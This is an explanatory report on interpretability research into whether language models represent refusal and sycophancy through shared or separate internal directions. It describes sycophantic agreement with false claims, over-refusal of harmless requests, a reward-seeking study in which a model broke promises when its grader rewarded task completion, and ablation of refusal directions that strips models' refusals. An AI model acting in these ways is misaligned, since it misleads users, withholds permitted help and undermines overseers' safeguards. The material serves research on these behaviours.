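# Do Language Models Represent Refusal and Sycophancy Together or Separately?

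## What are refusal and sycophancy, and how are they measured inside a model?

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, and it is sycophantic when it agrees with the user, or flatters them, more than the facts warrant. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing numbers internally to produce each one. Researchers have looked for both behaviours in these numbers as well as in the text. For each behaviour, they have found directions in the space of these numbers that track it or can be used to change it.

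Refusal and sycophancy may have a common cause inside the model. One candidate is an approval-tracking mechanism, an internal estimate of how much someone will approve of a response, which then shapes what the model writes. Such an estimate might favour flattery in one conversation and a refusal in another, depending on whose approval the model is estimating. A simpler candidate is general compliance, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says or asks without estimating approval. The two behaviours may instead be separate dispositions that only sound related when people describe them in English. All three possibilities could produce the same transcripts, so telling them apart requires measuring the model's internals.

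### Declining, agreeing and praising

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of refusal. A user asks for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, and Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, replies that it cannot create content that defames anyone.

Softer answers are harder to label, and studies label them differently. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counted answers that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues judged a response only by whether it did the task, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. They also sorted refusals by the reason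 given: a missing capability, the provider's policy, the wrongness of the act, or no reason at all. A model may write "I can't" both when it lacks the tool to open a file and when it will not help with a poisoning, but there is little reason to expect the same computation behind both answers. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request, which is not evidence about the model's own activations.

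Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a user who wanted guidance on building a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Llama-3-8B answered that it could not create such a site. Their audit of 21 open-weight models separately measured the share of benign prompts that a model refuses and the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), although 21 models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction. A study that counts only refusals of harmful requests therefore does not measure over-refusal.

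For sycophancy the standard small example is a subtraction, which Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use. A user writes that they believe 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model believes. The model says 5. This is sycophantic agreement, provided that the same model says 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. If the user had claimed 6 and the model had said 6, that would be genuine agreement. Write c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y\* for the truth:

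- sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y\*
- genuine agreement: y = c and c = y\*

This condition matters because a model that cannot subtract would also sometimes answer 5, and that would be a mistake rather than deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only problems that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. The right answer had to be at least about 2.7 times as probable as the most probable wrong one, and had to appear in at least 80% of 50 samples.

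Sycophantic praise is distinct from sycophantic agreement. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" contains both, but a model can also call the user brilliant while correcting them, or repeat the error without a compliment. Agreement can be checked against the truth, whereas praise is excessive only relative to a context. Warm congratulations on a sum suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. A follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the ability expected of that user, and counts only the surplus. Even so, two experienced schoolteachers who judged whether responses contained excessive praise agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ = 0.581, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 2025 arithmetic study avoided this problem by introducing the user as a mathematics professor,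 so that any compliment on 18 − 12 would be insincere.

Other researchers define sycophancy differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured sycophancy as taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, or failing to question how the user framed a request for advice. One laboratory's "sycophancy" vector may therefore come from examples that another laboratory would label differently.

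### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (usually abbreviated MLP), which processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the list. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

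h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

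An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A single coordinate need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the model would behave exactly the same if we rotated the whole space and the matrices that read from it and write to it in the same way. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. Two models also have no common set of axes, so a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction must come from the same model to be compared number by number.

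The position in the text where an activation is read also matters. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the fixed tokens that follow the user's request, before the answer begins. In the arithmetic study, Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of the response, when the text already contains the agreement. Activations read at the end may partly reflect what the response says, as well as what led the model to write it.

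### From a contrast set to a direction

Researchers usually start with a contrast set, two groups of examples that ideally differ only in the behaviour of interest. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. These groups differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in the answers they get, and any of these differences can affect the result.

The simplest way to get a direction out of a contrast set is difference-in-means. Run the model on every example, record the activation h at a chosen layer and token, average within each group, and subtract:

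v = (mean of h where the behaviour is present) − (mean of h where it is absent)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless requests give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference-in-means vector is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction.

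The dot product h·r measures how far an activation h extends along r. For (4, 5), it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The other harmful request scores 9.2, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6. A cut-off at 5.3, halfway between the group means, sorts all four correctly.

That cut-off is a crude probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. Researchers more often fit the probe's weights to labelled examples instead of subtracting means, then test it on new examples. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation).

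A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), stresses that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses that information. A model that is good at arithmetic may well represent the fact that the user's 5 is wrong, and a probe could find that fact even if the model never defers to anyone.

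### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction matters for behaviour one has to change it. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

For the harmless request at (1, 3), setting α = 1 moves the activation to (4, 7) and raises its score along r from 3.0 to 8.0, among the scores of the harmful requests. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now decline a request it would otherwise have answered. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Setting α = 4 moves the same starting point to (13, 19), with a score of 23. This is far outside the range of the contrast set, so a change in behaviour at that strength is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily works. Values of α from different studies are not comparable unless the vectors have the same length.

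Contrastive activation addition is a version of steering that builds the vector from matched pairs, such as the same question followed by a sycophantic answer and by a candid one. The researcher takes the difference in activations within each pair, averages the differences, and adds the result at every token after the prompt. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is still difference-in-means. Pairing makes the contrast cleaner because both sides share a topic, which cancels out in the subtraction.

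Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding to it:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

For the harmful request at (4, 5), h·r is 6.4 and (h·r)r is (3.84, 5.12), so ablation leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores exactly zero along r. Steering with α = −1 would have given (1, 1), which still scores 1.4. Ablation removes the whole component along r, whatever its size, so it also lowers the score of harmless requests from their ordinary level, 2.8 in this example, to zero. Here it removes one of only two dimensions, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions it would leave 4,095 untouched. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token but steer at a single layer.

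Interventions test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If steering along v produces refusals, v can control refusal on the prompts tested. If ablating r stops refusals, refusal on those prompts depends on something that lies along r.

Neither result shows how the unmodified model comes to refuse. Adding a vector that only made the words "I'm sorry" more likely would also produce refusals, even if the model normally arrives at them in a different way. Ablation can stop a behaviour by damaging something that many behaviours need, so careful studies check that the model's other abilities survive. The evidence is stronger when a probe and an intervention both succeed, but it still doesn't show which parts of the model write the direction and which parts read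 it.

### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

For v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For w = (4, −3) it is 0, because the two vectors are perpendicular, and for w = (−3, −4) it is −1. The sign depends on which group the researcher subtracted from which, so a negative cosine between a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction could still indicate a strong relation.

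The size of a cosine similarity has to be judged against a baseline. A cosine of 0.2 is very small in two dimensions, but it would be far beyond chance in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. Real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions, however, so unrelated directions from the same model can align more than random ones do. Directions for other, irrelevant behaviours are therefore a more informative baseline than random directions.

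Comparing the directions of two vectors doesn't show whether the model uses the features independently. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out in the arithmetic study that a later layer may treat two features alike even if they lie in different directions. Vectors can also align when the model represents the two behaviours separately. For example, if apologetic wording separates the groups in both contrast sets, the refusal and sycophancy vectors will align because of that wording. Steering with one vector and measuring the other behaviour is a more direct test.

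### Features and circuits

A contrast set can only reveal directions for behaviours that researchers chose to contrast. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the activations instead. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called an SAE feature. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the directions used. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which means at least 65,000 directions for a 4,096-dimensional activation.

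SAEs have so many features because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or at the words it makes more likely. If one feature were active both when a model flatters and when it refuses, the two behaviours might share a representation, but researchers would still need to show that intervening on the feature changes both. Some SAE features never activate, and broad features can absorb specific ones. The reconstruction is also never perfect, so the features may leave out part of what the model computes.

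A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that produces a specified behaviour. The components may be attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer), MLPs or SAE features. Researchers often find circuits by activation patching. They run the model on two nearly identical inputs, such as the subtraction with and without the user's false claim, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every connection takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, then patch the connections with the largest estimates. The circuit is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when they disable everything outside the circuit.

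Circuit analysis comes closer than the other tools to describing how the unmodified model produces a behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues note that a circuit depends on the behaviour, metric and pair of inputs that the researcher chose. A refusal circuit and a sycophancy circuit could differ only because their input pairs differed. They could also overlap only because both contain components that the model needs for any answer. Testing for this requires a third circuit, for an unrelated task.

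## What would one approval-tracking mechanism predict?

An approval-tracking mechanism could make refusal and sycophancy rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on whose approval the model estimates. Users are usually displeased when a model refuses their requests, so a model that estimated the user's approval would tend to flatter more and refuse less. A rater who scores answers against a safety policy may approve of the same refusal. If that rater also likes agreeable answers, estimating the rater's approval would increase both refusal and sycophancy.

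### What a refusal costs, and with whom

Refusals do seem to lower users' approval. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation in chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. Thirteen pairings of a model with a pool of conversations had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the rate of sending another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no distinguishable effect. But users can send another message without approving of the last response. In one of the six, the estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. Votes are a closer measure of approval. Kireyev cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut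 a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Users also dislike refusals that don't judge them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the refusals cited a lack of knowledge or gave no reason. The 599 participants were less satisfied with these refusals than with made-up answers, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate than true ones. Reactions also depend on how the model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

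If a model refused in the way that lost the least user approval, it would presumably soften its refusals. But Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals were explicit, only 3% opened with an explanation, and no model hedged. This is weak evidence that user approval isn't the main influence on refusal, because training could determine how a refusal is worded separately from what triggers it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can track an evaluator. It treats the user, the developer and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training) as separate authorities whose wishes can conflict. The researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint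 broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The experiment didn't involve flattery or refusal of harmful requests, but it makes it plausible that models internally estimate an evaluator's approval. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may rely on user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, so one model could track both.

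### Four hypotheses

Suppose that researchers have found two directions in the same model, one pointing towards more refusal and the other towards more sycophancy.

If the model estimates the user's approval and favours responses that score well, anything that strengthens this preference makes flattery more likely and refusal less likely. The sycophancy and refusal directions should then be partly opposed.

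If a single mechanism estimates an evaluator's approval, it should raise both refusal and sycophancy, and their directions should partly align. This prediction also assumes that the model has learned to expect the evaluator to like agreement as well as refusals of harmful requests. An evaluator who valued candour would reduce sycophancy.

A general tendency to comply would lead a model both to endorse false claims and to answer requests it should decline, but it explains unrequested praise less well. Calling a behavior "sycophancy" doesn't show that the model is seeking approval. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the term implies seeking human approval, but none of the measures they reviewed tests how humans perceive the responses. They suggest the term "agreeableness bias" when a study has measured only agreement.

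The last hypothesis is that the dispositions are separate, in which case researchers should be able to change each without changing the other.

| Hypothesis | Cosine between the directions | Steering towards sycophancy | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's approval | Negative | Fewer refusals | Removing the shared component lowers sycophancy and raises refusal |
| Evaluator's approval | Positive | More refusals | Removing the shared component lowers both |
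| General compliance | Negative | Fewer refusals | Removing the shared component lowers sycophancy and raises refusal |
| Separate dispositions | No larger than for unrelated behaviours | Refusals unchanged | Removing either direction leaves the other behaviour intact |

These cases assume that the model tracks the approval of only the user or only an evaluator. If it tracked both, the two contributions could cancel and leave a cosine near zero.

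The table's more serious problem is that the rows for the user's approval and general compliance are identical. A sycophancy vector that suppresses refusals would be equally consistent with a model that predicts the user's displeasure and one that simply follows instructions.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) shows how the ambiguity arises in a training experiment. The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on sycophantic answers while adding an SAE feature associated with sycophancy to the activations. The feature already produced some of the sycophancy, so fine-tuning built less of it into the weights. With the feature removed, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning. In the largest model, the sycophancy rate was 53.5 percentage points lower, but the refusal rate on 296 harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest,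 sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and refusal was also lower, by 7.1 points. Random features could match the gains in refusal. So far, these results look like evidence that sycophancy and refusal are separate dispositions.

Wang and colleagues then took the same 296 requests and added a suffix that invoked praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. With the suffix, ordinary sycophancy training had cut the largest model's refusals by 27.7 points. The checkpoint they selected for this test regained 26.4 of those points, nearly five times its gain without the suffix. Lower sycophancy therefore went with more refusal under pressure, which is expected whether the model tracks the user's approval or has a general tendency to comply. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the suffixes mixed social cues with instructions to comply.

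### Separating approval from compliance

One way to separate them is to hold the request or claim fixed and vary what the user says they would like. For example, the user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 could mention in one version that they enjoy being agreed with, and in another that they think well of people who catch their mistakes. For refusal, the same harmful request could come from one user who says that a refusal would disappoint them and from another who says that it would reassure them, because they want to know whether the model is safe for their children to use.

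If the model tracks the user's approval, corrections and refusals should become more common when the user would welcome them. If the model is generally compliant, their frequency should change little, since the claim and the request stay the same. The same holds if the model tracks an evaluator's approval, unless it assumes the evaluator rewards pleasing the user.

"Please correct me" is a request, so a compliant model would correct the user in order to obey it. The user should therefore describe a preference without asking for anything. A harder test would set approval against compliance. The user tells the model to agree, but the prompt includes a note that this user gives high ratings to assistants that hold their ground. If the model then disagreed, general compliance would be hard to use as an explanation, although the model might still read the note as an implied request.

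The test also has to count any shift towards a cue from the user, whether or not the shift makes the response worse. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a response sycophantic only if such a shift makes it less well grounded or less independent. By that rule, a model that corrected the sum because the user enjoys correction would not be sycophantic, but its response would still be good evidence of approval-tracking.

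Researchers have tried parts of this. *SyPS* (2026) measures how sycophancy changes with social cues, such as a desire for validation or a request for independent judgement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the audience instead. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions together with a user's false claim, and told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond or that only a private grader would see it. The false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. They also gave the models a side task in which the best choice depended on who would see the answer, to check that the models understood this information and could use it.

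That result is evidence against the idea that models agree with false claims mainly because they keep estimating how the user will react. It doesn't rule out such an estimate, because the models were told in both conditions that only factual correctness affected their score, so they had little reason to please the user. A habit learned from being rewarded for approval could also persist after a model stopped estimating approval. The models also replied with only an option letter, so they couldn't praise the user.

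Shapira and colleagues propose a rival explanation, in-context updating, in which models revise their answers based on information in the prompt and give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. Models adopted the same false claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source than when the user made it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Like general compliance, in-context updating involves no estimate of approval, but it applies only to claims. It has no obvious role when a harmful request contains no claims, though it might explain why a model answers a user who claims to be a nurse. If in-context updating fully explained sycophantic agreement, refusal could well be a separate disposition.

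Stating preferences in the prompt has a further drawback, which Højmark and colleagues warn about: a capable model may realise that it is being tested and give the answer it expects the tester to be looking for. They therefore trained beliefs into the model with documents. They also gave the authorities opposing preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The same design would suit refusal. One copy of a model would learn that users value refusals while graders reward answers, and a second copy would learn the reverse. The difference in their refusal rates would indicate whose approval mattered more.

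### How approval could hide in a cosine

The following example is the author's own and uses no data from a real model. Let u, v and w be perpendicular directions of length 1. Here v stands for approval, u for everything else that separates refusals from other answers, and w for everything else that separates sycophantic answers from candid ones:

- refusal direction: r = u + a·v
- sycophancy direction: s = w + b·v

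Only the v terms overlap, so the dot product is ab and

cos(r, s) = ab / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

With a = b = 0.5, the cosine is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If approval raises sycophancy but lowers refusal, a becomes −0.5 and the cosine becomes −0.2. Even with a = b = 1, where approval contributes as much to each direction as everything else does, the cosine is only 0.5.

If b = 0, the cosine is zero. This can happen even in a model where approval drives both behaviours, because b depends on the contrast set. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so any approval component tied to agreement may cancel in the subtraction.

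A contrast set can also produce overlap that isn't in the model. One of the seven domains in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy examples was harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer was to comply. Suppose every pair in such a set differs by w, and one pair in seven also differs by −u. The difference-in-means would be w − u/7, which has a cosine of −0.14 with a refusal direction of u even though no approval-tracking mechanism is involved.

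Cross-steering and cross-ablation have the same problem. With a = b = 0.5, adding s moves an activation along the refusal direction only a fifth as far as adding r does. Ablating r turns s into w + 0.4v − 0.2u, which still has most of its approval component. Sycophancy could therefore persist after the refusal direction is removed, even if approval caused both behaviours. A stronger test would estimate v itself, perhaps by pairing the same response with users who would welcome it and users who would not, and then ablate v.

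### What counts as a large cosine

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 3,584 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.017, so a cosine of −0.2 is about 12 standard deviations from zero. But the overlap is still small, because only 4% of one vector's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along the other.

Random vectors are too weak a control, though, because real activations do not spread evenly over all 3,584 dimensions. If both contrast sets produced vectors confined to the same 25 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine would be about 1/√25 = 0.2, and a cosine of −0.2 would be only one standard deviation from zero.

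Raw activations for different sentences can point in nearly the same direction. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a baseline cosine similarity across 20 neutral sentences of 0.845 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.988 in Gemma-3. Difference-in-means removes what the two groups share, including most of this common component, but the remaining variation may still be uneven across directions.

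*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with three kinds of control. The first is a fully random direction that matches the steering direction only in scale. The second is a random direction within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most, where the cosine between two directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 by chance. The third uses the real matched pairs but randomly flips the sign of the difference within each pair before averaging, which is meant to break the consistent link with the behaviour.

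It also helps to know how similar two estimates of the same direction are when they come from different data. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the other half's anger direction and 0.60 with its surprise direction. When the directions came from the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices. Shared topics or prompt templates could likewise inflate the similarity between refusal and sycophancy directions. Researchers should build the two directions from separate prompts, then compare their cosine with the cosine between two estimates of each direction, also built from separate prompts.

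## Does refusal have a single representation?

In 2024, refusal seemed to have a single representation. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one such direction in each. Removing it reduced refusals, and adding it produced them. Later researchers have reproduced both effects, but they have also found more than one such direction, and they dispute what any of them represents. Any comparison with sycophancy therefore depends on which refusal direction researchers choose.

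### One direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues built their contrast set from 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The template around each request to a chat model ends with a few tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. They computed a difference-in-means vector at each of these tokens in every layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. They tested every candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

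The vector was chosen for its effects, so its success shows that each model has at least one direction of this kind, but not that there is only one.

In the final test, on new prompts, the models without intervention refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and very few of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful instructions, and adding it raised the rate for harmless ones. Replications by other researchers indicate the size of these effects. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem ablated a direction built in the same way in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction at the best layer led Llama-3-8B to refuse every harmless instruction.

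Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is too strong for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which still refused a fifth of the harmful requests. "Sufficient" is better supported, but it doesn't explain what the direction does. When they added it to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Either the direction led the model to treat yoga as harmful, or it triggered a refusal that the model then justified.

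### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones can't separate these explanations, because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that were answered and harmless requests that were refused in three models. They measured whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones.

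At the last token of the user's message, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model would go on to refuse still resembled other harmless requests. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the template. On Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Taking the directions from different tokens could have lowered that figure, so the researchers' behavioural test is stronger evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

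In that test, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly changes the reply. On this evidence, the model's answer about yoga looks more like a refusal with a reason attached than a change in what it believes about yoga.

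However, subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" on harmless requests, where it is the wrong answer. Part of the direction may favour negative words over affirmative ones, whatever the question.

Sycophancy can involve a similar separation between judgement and decision. A model that answers a request while representing it as harmful resembles one that endorses 18 − 12 = 5 although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In both cases, the output departs from information the model has. An estimate of the user's approval could cause this, but so could a general tendency to comply, and Zhao and colleagues tested neither. They found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness representation almost unchanged, but persuasive rewording sometimes made models represent a harmful request as harmless. Social pressure from a user may therefore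 affect the judgement as well as the decision.

### Many directions with the same effect

Difference-in-means produces one vector for each layer and token, so it is poorly suited to finding how many directions control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it induced refusal and ablating it suppressed refusal while leaving the model's answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

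They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. They describe such a region as a cone, built from perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With N = 2, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The cosine between its two edges is zero, yet each edge and every mixture of the two controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions.

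Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing b₁ at one layer changes the input to the next, which may then produce a smaller component along b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected in later layers. Several refusal directions met it, which is evidence for more than one mechanism. But an optimiser found these directions by searching for ones that can control the model, and the model may not ordinarily use all of them.

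The optimised directions also had smaller side effects. Without intervention, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Ablating the usual difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 52.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include something that affects truthfulness but isn't needed for refusal. This could create an overlap with sycophantic agreement, which also involves endorsing falsehoods.

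Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven directions in each of three models, using contrast sets that included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person ("humanizing"), tasks the model has no tools for, and questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because two estimates of the same category's direction from different prompts had cosine similarities of about 0.96 or more.

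About a third of the cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6. These are harder to interpret because a shared comparison group can produce such values on its own. Ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting the average activation for prompts from the same benign pool. If the average activations for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions is cos 60°, or 0.5.

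Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. At the highest strength, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Any sufficiently strong push towards refusal would do this, so lower strengths are more informative. At strength 30, the crime direction produced refusal rates of 98% on prompts that called for refusal and 66% on benign ones. The humanizing direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the crime direction, yet at strength 60 it gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, with rates of 100% and 66%. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen-7B, which barely changed either rate.

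The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal induced by the humanizing direction, and harm or ethics in every refusal induced by the general safety direction. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, one steered model said that it had no body. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the humanizing direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

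When directions were ablated, however, removing any single category's direction from Gemma overturned at most 14.1% of its refusals of harmful prompts, while removing one direction built from a mixture of prompts overturned 81.1%. The main results section attributes the 81.1% to equal sampling from all eleven categories, but the appendix attributes it to the best run of a more selective mixture. Equal sampling averaged 45.8%, which is still far more than any single-category direction achieved.

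A two-dimensional example can reproduce all of this. Suppose a later layer adds an activation's two coordinates and the model refuses whenever the sum exceeds 3.

| Activation | Intervention | Result | Sum | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, (1, 1) | None | (1, 1) | 2 | Answers |
| Harmless, (1, 1) | Add 3 along the first axis | (4, 1) | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmless, (1, 1) | Add 3 along the second axis | (1, 4) | 5 | Refuses |
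| Harmful, (4, 4) | None | (4, 4) | 8 | Refuses |
| Harmful, (4, 4) | Ablate the first axis | (0, 4) | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmful, (4, 4) | Ablate the diagonal between the axes | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |

A hypothetical model could carry its refusal signal along two perpendicular axes, with a later layer that uses only their sum. Adding either axis would then have the same effect on refusal, and ablating one would not prevent refusal because the other would still carry enough of the signal. Real models may be more complicated, but the example shows that two directions with a cosine of zero can act through a single mechanism.

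SAE features give some support for a shared mechanism. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. Lists this long probably include many weakly related features, and the shared benign prompts could account for some of the overlap. Steering provides better evidence, since using only ten features per category produced a similar trade-off, while random features had much weaker effects.

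### Not knowing and not being allowed

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one example, the model should refuse a request for a fictional person's phone number because it lacks the information to answer, and should refuse the same request about a real private individual to protect that person's privacy. Each of these prompts is paired with a closely worded control that the model should answer. The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

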